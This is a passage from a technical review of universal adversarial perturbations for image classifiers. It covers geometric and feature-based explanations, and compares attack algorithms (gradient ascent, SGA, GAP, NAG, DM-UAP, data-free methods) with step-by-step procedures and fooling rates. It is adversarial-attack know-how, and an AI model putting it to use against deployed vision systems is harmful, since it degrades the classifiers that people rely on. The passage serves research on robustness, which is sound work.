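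The curved-boundary theorem drops the assumption about normals. It assumes instead that there is a subspace of m dimensions in which, for most directions v, the image's region fits inside such a disc when cut along the plane of v and the normal. The number κ measures how tightly the disc curves, with larger κ meaning a smaller disc, and β is the share of directions in the subspace that may fail the condition. Then some fixed vector no longer than

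√(2 log(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. The second term is the sideways distance from the disc example, up to a constant. The first allows for vectors that happen to lean away from the boundary. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 31 for κ = 0.01 and about 10 for κ = 0.04. CaffeNet's 2,000 is about 39 in these units, so even mild curvature would be enough, if the disc condition holds there.

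The group tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They computed the average Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature) at the boundary points nearest to 100 training images, and used its leading eigenvectors to span the subspace. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was positively curved on average along these directions, provided the subspace was small. Random vectors from the subspace changed nearly 85% of validation labels, at a fifth of the norm that ordinary random noise needs. Algorithm 1 gave comparable results but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from a subspace of normals did worse on the same network, which is the best evidence that curvature explains something the flat account does not.

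The group also plotted slices of CaffeNet's decision boundary. The boundary curved strongly in the direction of a perturbation from Algorithm 1, although the algorithm does not use curvature, and was nearly flat in random directions. If any vector from a shared curved subspace can serve as a universal perturbation, that would explain why different runs of Algorithm 1 gave nearly perpendicular patterns and why retraining VGG-F on ten of them helped so little. The subspaces for two CIFAR-10 networks partly overlapped, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

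However, the theorem's assumption is stronger than a condition on average curvature at the boundary, because the disc has to contain the region all the way out to the length of the perturbation. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) raise the related objection that the theorem defines curvature relative to each image's closest boundary point, which is hard to verify in practice.

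Their own bound uses quantities that one can estimate from held-out data. For a two-label classifier with a smoothly changing gradient and a small enough budget ε, it states

fooling rate ≥ P( m(x) ≤ αε/2 ) − s − w

where m(x) is the classifier's score divided by the length of its gradient, an estimate of the distance to the boundary. The number α is a required degree of alignment between the gradient and the attacker's direction, s is the share of images that fall short of it, and w is the share with weak gradients. The bound is high when many images lie close to the boundary and their gradients point in similar directions. In tests on two-layer networks and on a LeNet that separates handwritten 0s from 8s, the measured rates stayed above it. As in the flat theorem, though, the attacker may choose the sign for each image.

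Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that one perturbation can work on many images without shared directions. If the images with one label fill a high-dimensional ball evenly, almost all of them lie near its surface, because almost all of the ball's volume is there. In 150,000 dimensions, adding a random vector whose length is 4% of the radius would push practically all of them out. On CaffeNet, a random vector with 4% of the average image norm changed only 10% of labels, so natural images evidently don't fill a ball evenly.

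### Perturbations from a layer's Jacobian

One can also look for a universal perturbation without locating the decision boundary. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, search for the pattern that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers. If f(x) is the layer's output for image x, then for a small perturbation v

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v

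where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel value. They choose v to maximise the sum of ‖J(x)v‖ raised to the power q over a batch of images, using the q-norm and keeping the largest pixel change at 10. The solution is a generalised singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of each other.

For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so they never build it. They use the power method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors:

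1. Start from some pattern v and multiply it by the stacked Jacobian, which gives the change in the layer's outputs for every image.
2. Raise the size of each change to the power q − 1 and keep its sign, so that large changes count for more.
3. Multiply by the transposed Jacobian to get back to pixel space.
4. Keep only the sign of each value, then repeat from step 1.

Step 4 follows from the l-infinity budget. The final pattern, scaled to that budget, shifts every pixel value up or down by the full 10.

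With 64 images and q = 10, the best perturbations changed 52% of labels on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. On VGG-19, 16 images gave 56%, and with q = 5 the rate levelled off at around 63%. When the pair ran the original code with 128 images, it reached roughly 20%. But Algorithm 1 does better with plenty of data, reaching 77.8% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images. The Jacobian method seems to find a fairly good shared direction from few images, then gains little from more.

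The explanation behind the method is less secure than its results. Khrulkov and Oseledets reason that a large disturbance in one layer will probably grow into a changed label further on. If so, layers with larger singular values should give higher fooling rates, and they mostly don't:

| Layer | VGG-16, singular value | VGG-16, fooling rate | VGG-19, singular value | VGG-19, fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
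| block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value gives the highest fooling rate. Khrulkov and Oseledets acknowledge that a larger singular value doesn't necessarily mean a higher fooling rate, but they see a rough correspondence between networks, with VGG-19 generally having larger singular values and higher fooling rates than VGG-16. In these four layers, however, VGG-16's singular values are 1.5 to 2 times as large as VGG-19's. The fooling rate therefore depends less on the size of the disturbance than on what is disturbed.

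Early layers generally worked better than late ones, and the most effective patterns looked like dense edges. The VGG-19 perturbation changed 60% of labels on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet-50, more than the perturbations computed on those networks themselves. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of different designs all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts all of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* also describes edges and textures as features that convolutional networks share across datasets. It mentions a later attack, L4A, that targets the lower layers because they change least when someone retrains a network for a new task. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) returns to the singular-vector approach.

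The method is closely related to the matrix of normals. If f is the difference between the scores of the two leading labels, each Jacobian is a single row, the gradient of that difference, which points along the normal near the boundary. With l2 lengths, the best v is the first singular vector of the stacked gradients. The matrix N contains nearly the same directions but weights every image equally, while this method gives more weight to images with longer gradients. If f is instead the output of a hidden layer, the method needs no labels, so an attacker could apply it unchanged to an image encoder whose class boundaries depend on text embeddings.

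### The perturbation as the dominant feature

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, strong enough that the photograph acts as noise to the network. This reverses the usual view, in which the photograph is the signal and the perturbation is noise.

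Their test compares all 1,000 of the network's class scores for the image alone, the perturbation alone, and the two added together. They compute the Pearson correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for each part, and call the part with the higher correlation dominant. To validate the measure, they took 1,000 random pairs of photographs and added the two in each pair together. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of these cases.

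They then analysed a targeted universal perturbation, one designed to make the model assign every image to a chosen class, here "sea lion". The scores for the perturbed image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the photograph. With random noise instead, the scores kept a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean photograph, even at a typical shift of about 25 out of 255 per pixel value. With per-image perturbations, the photograph also remained the main influence on the scores, although the label changed.

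Zhang, Benz and colleagues report these comparisons for one randomly chosen photograph, with others in a supplement. An untargeted perturbation, the kind that Algorithm 1 produces, also had the higher correlation, but by a smaller margin. A perturbation optimised to be classified as a sea lion is a favourable case for a theory of dominant features.

If photographs are only background noise, as this account holds, it shouldn't matter which ones the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. On GoogLeNet, targeted perturbations computed from ImageNet images caused errors on 77.7% of test images, and those computed from three unrelated photograph collections caused errors on 76.4% to 76.8%. But perturbations computed from white images or Gaussian noise were less effective than those computed from photographs. The background evidently has to resemble natural images, so describing the photographs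 as only noise goes too far.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined what such features might be. They made targeted perturbations for a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad ImageNet classes and tested 64 randomly chosen patches of each pattern separately. The most effective patches were those people could most easily recognise as the target class, such as the shape of a bird. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or vertically, while the effect of per-image perturbations fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. This fits the idea that the network detects an object-like pattern wherever it appears.

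A further experiment suggests that these features are a poor sample of what the network uses to classify ordinary photographs. Park and colleagues gave each training image a random new label and added a perturbation towards that label, so that only the perturbation linked image and label. A new network trained on these images classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly when each perturbation was computed for a single image, and 23.2% when the perturbations were universal. Chance accuracy was 10%. When the group computed each perturbation on more images, accuracy fell unevenly, from 74.5% with one image to 57.4% with eight and 19.1% with 256. A pattern that works on every image apparently retains little of the detail that helps a network recognise real examples. The new network's accuracy could also have fallen because it simply memorised the repeated patterns.

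### Where the explanations overlap and where they differ

The geometric and feature accounts use different terms, but both hold that a network responds to certain directions in much the same way whatever the image. This would explain why a few hundred images, or even 16, can be enough to find such a direction.

Jetley and colleagues provide the clearest link. They found the most curved directions for each class and varied how much of one they added to an image. Adding a faint diamond-striped pattern made a network trained on CIFAR-10 classify a deer, and most other pictures, as a frog. When they plotted the frog score against the amount added, the curve had nearly the same shape for every image and mostly shifted up or down. The score was therefore roughly the sum of two parts, one depending on the added direction and the other on the rest of the image. This is close to what Zhang, Benz and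 colleagues mean by a feature that is independent of the image.

Jetley and colleagues also kept only the components of the test images that lay along a small number of highly curved directions. In many cases the networks kept most of their accuracy, while the flattest directions were of little use for classification. The directions that make a network vulnerable are therefore the ones it uses to classify images. Jetley and colleagues obtained similar results with singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations, so in practice the normals and the curvature seem to identify overlapping sets of directions. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) relates the size of the Jacobian at a given image to the distance to the closest adversarial example and to the curvature of the boundary.

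The two explanations differ in what they predict when the sign of the perturbation is reversed. If the boundary curves around the images, subtracting a pattern should work about as well as adding it. But if the pattern works because the network classifies it as a sea lion, there is no obvious reason why it should still do so with every pixel change reversed. Along the directions that Jetley and colleagues studied, the class score often rose with either sign, as the curvature explanation predicts. However, they had selected those directions for their curvature, which favours that outcome. Reversing perturbations computed without reference to curvature would be a fairer test and would take little computation.

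Transfer between networks is harder for the feature account to explain. Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed a sea-lion perturbation on AlexNet and added it to images for four other networks. Those networks misclassified 47% to 60% of the images, but labelled at most 0.13% of them "sea lion". The target label carried over to a substantial degree only between VGG-16 and VGG-19, for 14% of images in one direction and 45% in the other. Park and colleagues also found that universal perturbations transferred worse than per-image ones when only images given the target label counted as successes. The feature that the attacker put in is therefore usually not what causes the errors on an unfamiliar network. General damage to edges and textures, which Khrulkov and Oseledets propose, seems a better explanation.

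The networks' confidence supports the same conclusion. A dominant feature should produce a confident wrong answer, but the Jacobian perturbations often produced predictions with low confidence. VGG-19 classified one photograph as mashed potato with 68% confidence, and after the perturbation its top label was "flatworm" at 27%. As Khrulkov and Oseledets increased the strength of the perturbation on another image, the top probability fell until it was roughly equal to the second-highest. Universal perturbations may work for more than one reason. An algorithm that optimises for a class probably builds a feature of that class, while one that maximises disturbance in an early layer mainly damages the image's own features. The fooling rate does not distinguish between these effects.

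## Comparisons on image classifiers: perturbations computed from training images

Algorithm 1 is slow because it runs DeepFool on one image at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) wanted an attack fast enough to run while a network trains, so that the network could learn to resist it. They optimised the perturbation over batches of images, much as training optimises a network's weights. Most later methods also optimise over batches, but they differ in the loss, in how they combine gradients, and in whether they optimise the perturbation's pixels directly or a network that outputs them. Wang and colleagues use an evolutionary search without gradients, an approach they say few researchers have tried.

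### Batch gradient ascent

The attack needs a loss that is high when the network gets an image wrong. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to label y for the perturbed image. It is near zero when the network is sure of y and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a batch B and an l-infinity budget ξ, one update of the perturbation v is

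g = average over the images in B of ∇ᵥ min{ −log p(y), β }

v ← clip( v + α · sign(g) ) to the range from −ξ to ξ

Every pixel value moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the average loss, and clipping brings any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. The number β caps each image's loss. Later groups take y to be the network's label for the clean image, so the attacker doesn't need human-labelled images.

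Shafahi and colleagues compared gradient ascent with the original authors' code for Algorithm 1, using the same 5,000 ImageNet images, ten passes and an l-infinity budget of 10. On GoogLeNet, validation accuracy fell from 69.7% to 40.7% with Algorithm 1 and to 19.8% with gradient ascent. On VGG-16, it fell from 70.9% to 36.0% and 22.5%, respectively. Gradient ascent took 8 minutes on GoogLeNet, while Algorithm 1 took 2 hours 44 minutes. The group reports accuracy because the fooling rate also rises when a perturbation corrects a wrong label. Since both methods stopped after ten passes, the test shows which one lowers accuracy more in that many passes, but not how far Algorithm 1 would lower it if it ran longer.

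The type of step also affects how much the perturbation lowers accuracy. In a test on CIFAR-10, steps along the raw gradient lowered accuracy from 95.2% on clean images to 42.6%, and sign steps lowered it to 13.8%. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel value, gave 13.1% and 13.3%.

### How one image can dominate the loss

Without the cap, a single image can account for most of the gradient even after its predicted label has changed. In a classifier with two labels, the margin is the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one, and the predicted label changes when the margin drops below zero. For cross-entropy, lowering the margin by a small amount raises the loss by 1 − p(y) times that amount, where p(y) is the probability the classifier gives the right label.

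The classifier already mislabels image A. The probability of A's right label is one in a million, its margin is −13.8 and its loss is 13.8. Image B is still labeled correctly, with a probability of 0.9, a margin of 2.2 and a loss of 0.1. If raising one pixel value by a unit lowers A's margin by 1 and raises B's by 1, A's loss rises at a rate of 1.0 and B's falls at a rate of 0.1, so gradient ascent raises the pixel value. This gains nothing on A, which was already mislabeled, and makes B harder to fool.

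Lowering the pixel value by three units would have been better for the attacker because both images would then have the wrong label. B's margin would fall to −0.8, and A's would rise only to −10.8. But the average loss would drop from 7.0 to 6.0, so uncapped cross-entropy ranks a perturbation that fools both images below one that fools only A.

With β = 9, the value that Shafahi and colleagues used, A's loss is over the cap, so its gradient is zero. Only B's gradient determines the direction, so gradient ascent lowers the pixel value, and after three unit steps both labels are wrong. The group tested the cap on Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, with five random subsets of the training data. The attack was more successful with β = 9 than without a cap.

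A cap of 9 is quite loose, though, because it excludes an image only once the probability of its label is below about 1 in 8,000. An image whose label has fallen to a probability of 1% was misclassified long before that point, but it still has almost ten times the influence of image B.

### Adding up gradients before taking the sign

A weakness of the sign step is that it ignores how large a gradient is. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is −0.01 on one batch and 1.00 on the next. The two sign steps cancel, although the second gradient is 100 times as large. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding the gradients before taking the sign. In this example the sum is 0.99, so the pixel value goes up.

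Larger batches would also steady the gradient. Liu and colleagues found that they help up to a point, after which the average fooling rate across networks falls again. They suspect that very large batches lead to sharp optima, meaning perturbations that work well on the training images and the surrogate but lose much of their effect when either changes. Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), tries to keep the noise of small batches without the cancelling signs. With their settings for VGG-16, one update goes as follows:

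1. Take 250 images and make a temporary copy of v.
2. Draw 10 of the images, compute the gradient at the temporary copy, and store it.
3. Move the temporary copy by one sign step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 stored gradients.
5. Discard the temporary copy, add up the stored gradients, and move v by one sign step.

This processes four times as many images per update as a single pass over the batch, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. To check, the group kept the 100 small steps but used the temporary copy as the new v. This did clearly worse than adding up the gradients, so the extra computation doesn't explain the result.

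On VGG-16, SGA reached a white-box fooling rate of 98.0%, compared with 93.5% for ordinary batch gradient ascent using the same capped loss. On GoogLeNet, the two methods had nearly the same white-box rate (90.7% and 90.6%), but SGA raised the average over five networks from 68.6% to 73.6%, entirely through better transfer to other networks.

### Perturbation generators

Around the same time as the work on batch gradients, three groups trained a neural network, called a generator, to output the perturbation. The classifier stays frozen. Its gradient passes back to the perturbation, as before, and then to the generator's weights.

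Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, call their generator a universal adversarial network. Its input is a vector of 100 random numbers, and its output is a perturbation of the size of an image. They scale the output to a tenth of the budget at first and let it grow whenever training stalls. With c as the label that the classifier gives to the clean image, the loss to minimise is

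max{ log p(c) − log p(best other label), 0 } + α‖v‖

The first part reaches zero as soon as the label changes, so an image that the perturbation already fools no longer affects the perturbation. The second part penalises large perturbations.

On held-out images, Hayes and Danezis's method beat the original method in all six l-infinity comparisons but lost four of the six l2 comparisons, although they write that it consistently outperforms the original. Their rates can't be compared directly with those of other groups because they trained on 40,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, tested on the remaining 10,000, and counted every wrong label, including those that were wrong before the perturbation was added.

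Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, feed their generator one fixed random pattern, so training produces one perturbation. Their method, GAP, scales the output down to the budget and minimises

−log H, where H = −log p(true label)

H is the ordinary cross-entropy. The extra logarithm makes each further increase in H count for less. An alternative loss, which pushes every image towards the classifier's least likely label for the clean image, gave similar results.

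Under the l2 budget of 2,000, GAP's published rates were higher than the original method's on VGG-16 (93.9% against 90.3%) and VGG-19 (94.9% against 84.5%), but lower on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%). With the l-infinity budget of 10, GAP reached 83.7% on VGG-16 and 80.1% on VGG-19, a few points above the original. A third l-infinity comparison uses two different networks, with GAP reaching 82.7% on Inception-v3 and the original method 78.9% on GoogLeNet. The group took the original method's rates from the earlier paper, so the training images may differ as well.

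Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, wanted a generator that produces many different perturbations for the same classifier. The input is a vector of ten random numbers, and each new vector gives a new perturbation. The loss has two terms:

L = −log(1 − p(c)) + λ · D

The fooling term, −log(1 − p(c)), falls as the probability p(c) of the clean label c falls. To compute the diversity term D, NAG generates a batch of perturbations and adds one to each image, then shuffles the perturbations and adds them to the same clean images. This gives two perturbed versions of each image, and D is minus the total distance between the classifier's responses to the two versions. Minimising D therefore favours perturbations that change the classifier's response to the same image in different ways.

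More variety lowers the fooling rate. On ResNet-50, with λ = 0.1, the fooling rate was 89.0%, and 253 labels accounted for 95% of the classifier's answers. With λ = 10, the rate fell to 76.3% and the number of labels rose to 348. Mopuri and colleagues chose λ = 1, which gave a rate of 86.6% and 315 labels.

NAG comes closest to a fair comparison with the original experiment because it used the same l-infinity budget, ten training images per label and the same 50,000 validation images, though it also used 1,000 further images to decide when to stop training. Its white-box rate, averaged over 100 perturbations, was higher than the original on five of the six networks, by 0.4 points on VGG-F to 11.5 on GoogLeNet, and 0.7 points lower on VGG-16. Transfer generally improved too. For example, a NAG perturbation from GoogLeNet changed 56.4% of VGG-16's labels, compared with 39.2% for the original.

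Mopuri and colleagues also trained a generator against four networks at once. Its perturbations changed an average of 76.4% of labels on three other networks, compared with 71.3% for the best generator trained against only one of the four. These figures are more useful to a black-box attacker than the white-box ones, although all seven networks are convolutional. Hayes and Danezis could not obtain the code for NAG and failed to reproduce its results.

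### Which parts of the losses depend on classes

All these losses require the classifier's score for at least one label, but they differ in how much weight they give to images on which the perturbation already fools the classifier. The table applies each loss to images A and B from the example above. The two middle columns show how fast the loss changes as the image's margin changes, so only the ratio within a row matters.

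| Loss | Image A, already fooled | Image B, still correct | Term that needs a label or class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.0 | 0.1 | −log p(y): a label and its probability |
| Cross-entropy capped at 9 | 0 | 0.1 | the same |
| Hayes and Danezis | 0 | 1.0 | the log-probability gap: the clean label and its strongest rival |
| GAP | 0.07 | 0.95 | −log H: the true label and its probability |
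| NAG | about 0 | 0.9 | −log(1 − p(c)): the clean label and its probability |

All the generator losses give more weight to the image that is still classified correctly, without a cap. For GAP, this holds if the outer logarithm applies to each image separately, as in the formula. If it applied to the batch average, A would keep its tenfold influence.

Two of the loss terms can be computed without classes. The norm penalty of Hayes and Danezis depends only on the perturbation. NAG's diversity term normally compares the classifier's output probabilities, but Mopuri and colleagues also computed it from each of two convolutional layers in VGG-F. The fooling rates were 93.9% and 94.8%, compared with 93.6% for output probabilities, although the resulting patterns looked less varied. The diversity term can't replace the fooling term, because it only pushes two perturbed versions of an image apart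 and doesn't compare either of them with the clean image.

The optimisation procedures (batch gradient ascent, gradient aggregation and the generators) work with any loss that has a gradient with respect to the pixel values. An attacker could therefore use them against a model without fixed labels, but would need a different loss.

### Targeted and class-specific variants

To make a targeted universal perturbation, like the "sea lion" pattern of Zhang, Benz and colleagues, the attacker lowers the loss for the target label instead of raising it for the current one. GAP minimises log H with the target in place of the true label. With an l-infinity budget of 10, its perturbations made Inception-v3 assign the target label to 52.0% of validation images, averaged over ten random targets. The figure for "soccer ball" was 74.1%. Hayes and Danezis used their log-probability gap with the target label,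 and their perturbations for "golf ball" visibly contained a golf-ball pattern, as expected from the feature explanation.

Liu and colleagues mention CD-UAP, a method also by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, that aims to cause errors only on images of a chosen class. Such a class-specific perturbation leaves most images unaffected, so it does not meet the original definition of universality. The attacker also needs class labels to decide which images to target.

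### A comparison on the same networks and data

Tables that compare published rates for these methods often mix results from different experiments. The white-box table in Liu and colleagues' paper lists the original method's and NAG's results for CaffeNet under AlexNet, and GAP's result for Inception-v3 under GoogLeNet. Its SGA row is for a version with momentum. Zhang, Xu and colleagues repeat the misplaced figures in their own white-box table.

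Their second, more useful set of results covers six methods, each run with 10,000 and with 500 training images, on the same five networks and with the same budget of 10/255. Two of the methods make the attack harder during training, which is meant to make the perturbation work more widely. AT-UAP, which Maosen Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, alters each training image to raise the network's confidence in the image's label, then searches for a perturbation that still fools the network.

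Zhang, Xu and colleagues' own method, DM-UAP, also alters the network. For each batch it does the following:

1. Start from the original weights and adjust them slightly, in ten steps, so that the loss on the clean images falls.
2. Adjust the images, also in ten steps, so that their loss under the new weights falls further.
3. Update the perturbation to raise the loss for these weights and images.
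4. Restore the original weights and images before the next batch.

The permitted adjustments start small and grow over twenty passes through the data. The idea is that a perturbation that works on many slightly different versions of a network is less likely to depend on quirks of one set of weights. DM-UAP uses the original network's label for the clean image both when it adjusts the weights and images and when it updates the perturbation, so it depends on classes at least as much as its predecessors do.

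The table gives the group's results averaged over the five networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). The values in the transfer columns are averages over the twenty pairs in which the surrogate and target differ.

| Method | White-box, 10,000 images | White-box, 500 images | Transfer, 10,000 images | Transfer, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Algorithm 1) | 69.4% | 27.1% | 39.8% | 19.8% |
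| GAP | 81.9% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 36.3% |
| Batch gradient ascent | 91.7% | 60.4% | 56.1% | 32.2% |
| AT-UAP | 94.7% | 86.6% | 57.7% | 48.7% |
| SGA | 94.5% | 77.9% | 61.2% | 47.8% |
| DM-UAP | 95.9% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 59.4% |

With 10,000 images, most of the white-box improvement came from replacing Algorithm 1 with batch gradient ascent, which added 22 points on average. Later methods have added about four more. The original method's low rates on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 in these runs inflate the 22-point gain, but even its published rates average only 82.5% across the networks compared, with CaffeNet in place of AlexNet.

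Training a generator brought no clear advantage over optimising the pixels directly. With 10,000 images, GAP was ten points behind gradient ascent in the white-box test and four behind in transfer. With 500 images, it was four points behind in the white-box test and four ahead in transfer. In Liu and colleagues' runs with 500 images, GAP averaged 65.6% in the white-box test and gradient ascent averaged 63.0%. The main reason to use a generator is probably to get varied perturbations, as NAG does, which a defender might want for training. Speed is a weaker reason, since an attacker computes a universal perturbation only once.

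The recent methods help most when training images are scarce. DM-UAP reached a higher white-box rate with 500 images than plain gradient ascent with 10,000, and its lead over SGA in transfer grew from 3 points with 10,000 images to nearly 12 with 500. On ResNet-152 with 500 images, gradient ascent changed 18.9% of labels, SGA 43.0%, AT-UAP 80.5% and DM-UAP 83.9%. Adjusting the images therefore seems to account for most of the gain on this network, and adjusting the weights for less of it.

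DM-UAP's white-box lead with 10,000 images is too small to show which method is best. It averages 95.92%, practically the same as the 95.93% Liu and colleagues published for SGA with momentum. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also give two rates for SGA on GoogLeNet, 90.6% in one table and 88.5% in another, and that gap is larger than DM-UAP's average lead. The improvement in transfer is more convincing because DM-UAP had the highest average for all five surrogates, with both 10,000 and 500 images. It is also the slowest of the four gradient methods the group timed on VGG-16, taking 2 hours 21 minutes against 28 minutes for plain gradient ascent.

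## Comparisons on image classifiers: perturbations computed without training images

An attacker may have a network's weights but not the photographs its developers trained it on. DM-UAP did well with only 500 ImageNet images, and other methods use no photographs. Cross-entropy and similar losses use the network's label for a clean image, so methods without photographs need either a loss based only on the network's internal responses or a substitute for the photographs.

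### Maximising activations

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, give the network nothing but the perturbation as input. They start from random noise and adjust it until the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. Added to a photograph, the same pattern should set off so many spurious responses that later layers can't pick out what the photograph shows. If aᵢ(v) is the mean output of layer i when the network receives v alone, the loss to minimise is

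−log [ a₁(v) × a₂(v) × … × a_K(v) ]

with no pixel value changed by more than 10. Multiplying the outputs gives more weight to layers with weak responses than adding them would. Suppose two layers have mean outputs of 2 and 50. Doubling the 2 gives a product of 200 and a sum of 54, while raising the 50 to 60 gives a product of 120 and a sum of 62. The product favours the doubling and the sum favours the other change. Mopuri and Garg found that the product produced stronger perturbations.

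The loss has no minimum, so many pixel values soon reach the limit of 10, where clipping cancels further steps. Mopuri and Garg therefore shrink the pattern to half that limit every 300 steps and continue. The search took one to two minutes on three networks, while the original code took between one and four hours with 10,000 images. Batch gradient ascent also takes only minutes, so speed is no longer much of an advantage.

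Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, developed this into GD-UAP. They replaced the mean output with the l2 norm and shrank the pattern only when it had stopped changing much. They also changed the input. A perturbation alone has values between −10 and 10, while pixel values in a photograph go up to 255, so a pattern that excites the network by itself may have little effect on top of a photograph. GD-UAP can therefore add v to random noise d that has the same mean as the training images and almost the same range:

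−Σ_d log [ ‖ℓ₁(d + v)‖₂ × … × ‖ℓ_K(d + v)‖₂ ]

Here ℓᵢ is the output of layer i. The group also ran GD-UAP with real training images in place of d. That version isn't data-free, but it uses the same objective, so it shows what the images add.

The table gives white-box fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set with an l-infinity budget of 10. It includes class impressions, which are synthetic images.

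| Method | Input during the search | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no search | 12.6% | 12.9% | 10.3% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| Fast Feature Fool | perturbation alone | 81.6% | 80.9% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | not tested |
| GD-UAP | perturbation alone | 86.0% | 84.9% | 58.6% | 45.5% | 40.7% | 29.8% |
| GD-UAP | noise | 91.8% | 87.0% | 71.4% | 63.1% | 64.7% | 37.3% |
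| Class impressions | synthetic images | 92.4% | 89.0% | 75.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| GD-UAP | training images | 92.6% | 91.5% | 83.5% | 77.8% | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | training images | 93.7% | 93.3% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |

The last row uses the validation rates from the founding experiment. In their own comparison, Mopuri and colleagues seem to have copied the rates measured on the training images for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, and to have put them in the wrong columns.

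Averaged over the six networks, GD-UAP reached 58% with the perturbation alone, 69% with noise and 81% with training images. Without training images, it therefore lost about 12 points if the attacker knew the mean and range of the pixel values, and about 24 points otherwise. The loss was small on the shallow networks VGG-F and CaffeNet but large on ResNet-152, where GD-UAP with noise fell 47 points short of Algorithm 1. About 17 of those points come from the objective, since GD-UAP trailed Algorithm 1 by that much even with training images, and the other 29 or so come from the missing images.

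With the perturbation alone, GD-UAP did worse than Fast Feature Fool on VGG-16 and VGG-19, so most of its improvement over that method comes from the noise.

Both methods still use some photographs to decide which version of the pattern to keep. Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images, and GD-UAP used 1,000 images from a different collection, Pascal VOC. These images don't affect the gradient, so they probably matter little, but an attacker with no images would need another rule for stopping the search.

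### Class impressions

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, use the network to make substitutes for its training images. A class impression is an image that the network confidently assigns to a chosen class. To make one, they

1. start from random pixel values and choose a class, such as "squirrel monkey";
2. repeatedly change the pixels to raise the network's score for that class, while slightly rotating, scaling and cropping the image so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions;
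3. stop when the network's confidence reaches a level drawn at random between 55% and 99%, which gives a mix of easy and hard examples.

The group raises the class's raw score rather than the probability the network computes from it, because the probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall, which gives poor images. Ten impressions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make a training set of 10,000, the same size as in the founding experiment. The group then trains a perturbation generator on this set.

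The generator trained on class impressions uses nearly the same loss as NAG, which several of the same researchers trained on ten real images per class. Comparing the two methods therefore gives a fairly direct measure of how much real images help. NAG's white-box fooling rate was 94.1% on VGG-F, 77.6% on VGG-16 and 90.4% on GoogLeNet. The rates with class impressions were 2, 6 and 15 points lower, respectively.

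Perturbations from class impressions changed an average of 56% of labels when transferred between different networks, over thirty pairs, compared with 52% for Algorithm 1. The advantage may come from the generator rather than the synthetic images, since NAG also generally transferred better than Algorithm 1.

*Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) continues this approach with a related kind of synthetic image, on small networks and small pictures.

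### Unrelated photographs

An attacker without the training images could download other photographs. Mopuri and Garg tested this by running Algorithm 1 with images from Places-205, a collection of scenes, against networks trained on ImageNet. The fooling rate was 73.1% on CaffeNet but only 28.2% on GoogLeNet, half the rate Fast Feature Fool reached on that network without images. They concluded that methods using data depend strongly on the data the network was trained on.

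Zhang and colleagues' 2020 results, however, suggest that proxy images don't have to match the training data. Their targeted perturbations for GoogLeNet caused almost as many errors when computed from unrelated photographs as from ImageNet images. The proxy images don't have to show objects from the classes the network was trained on. The studies differ in their objectives and measures of success, but if matching images were essential, a gradient method should also have performed worse without them. The drop to 28.2% is probably due to a weakness of Algorithm 1, which other groups have also found hard to run well on GoogLeNet.

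The strict data-free setting is somewhat artificial for ordinary photographs, because an attacker who can run a network can also download a few thousand pictures.

### Procedural noise

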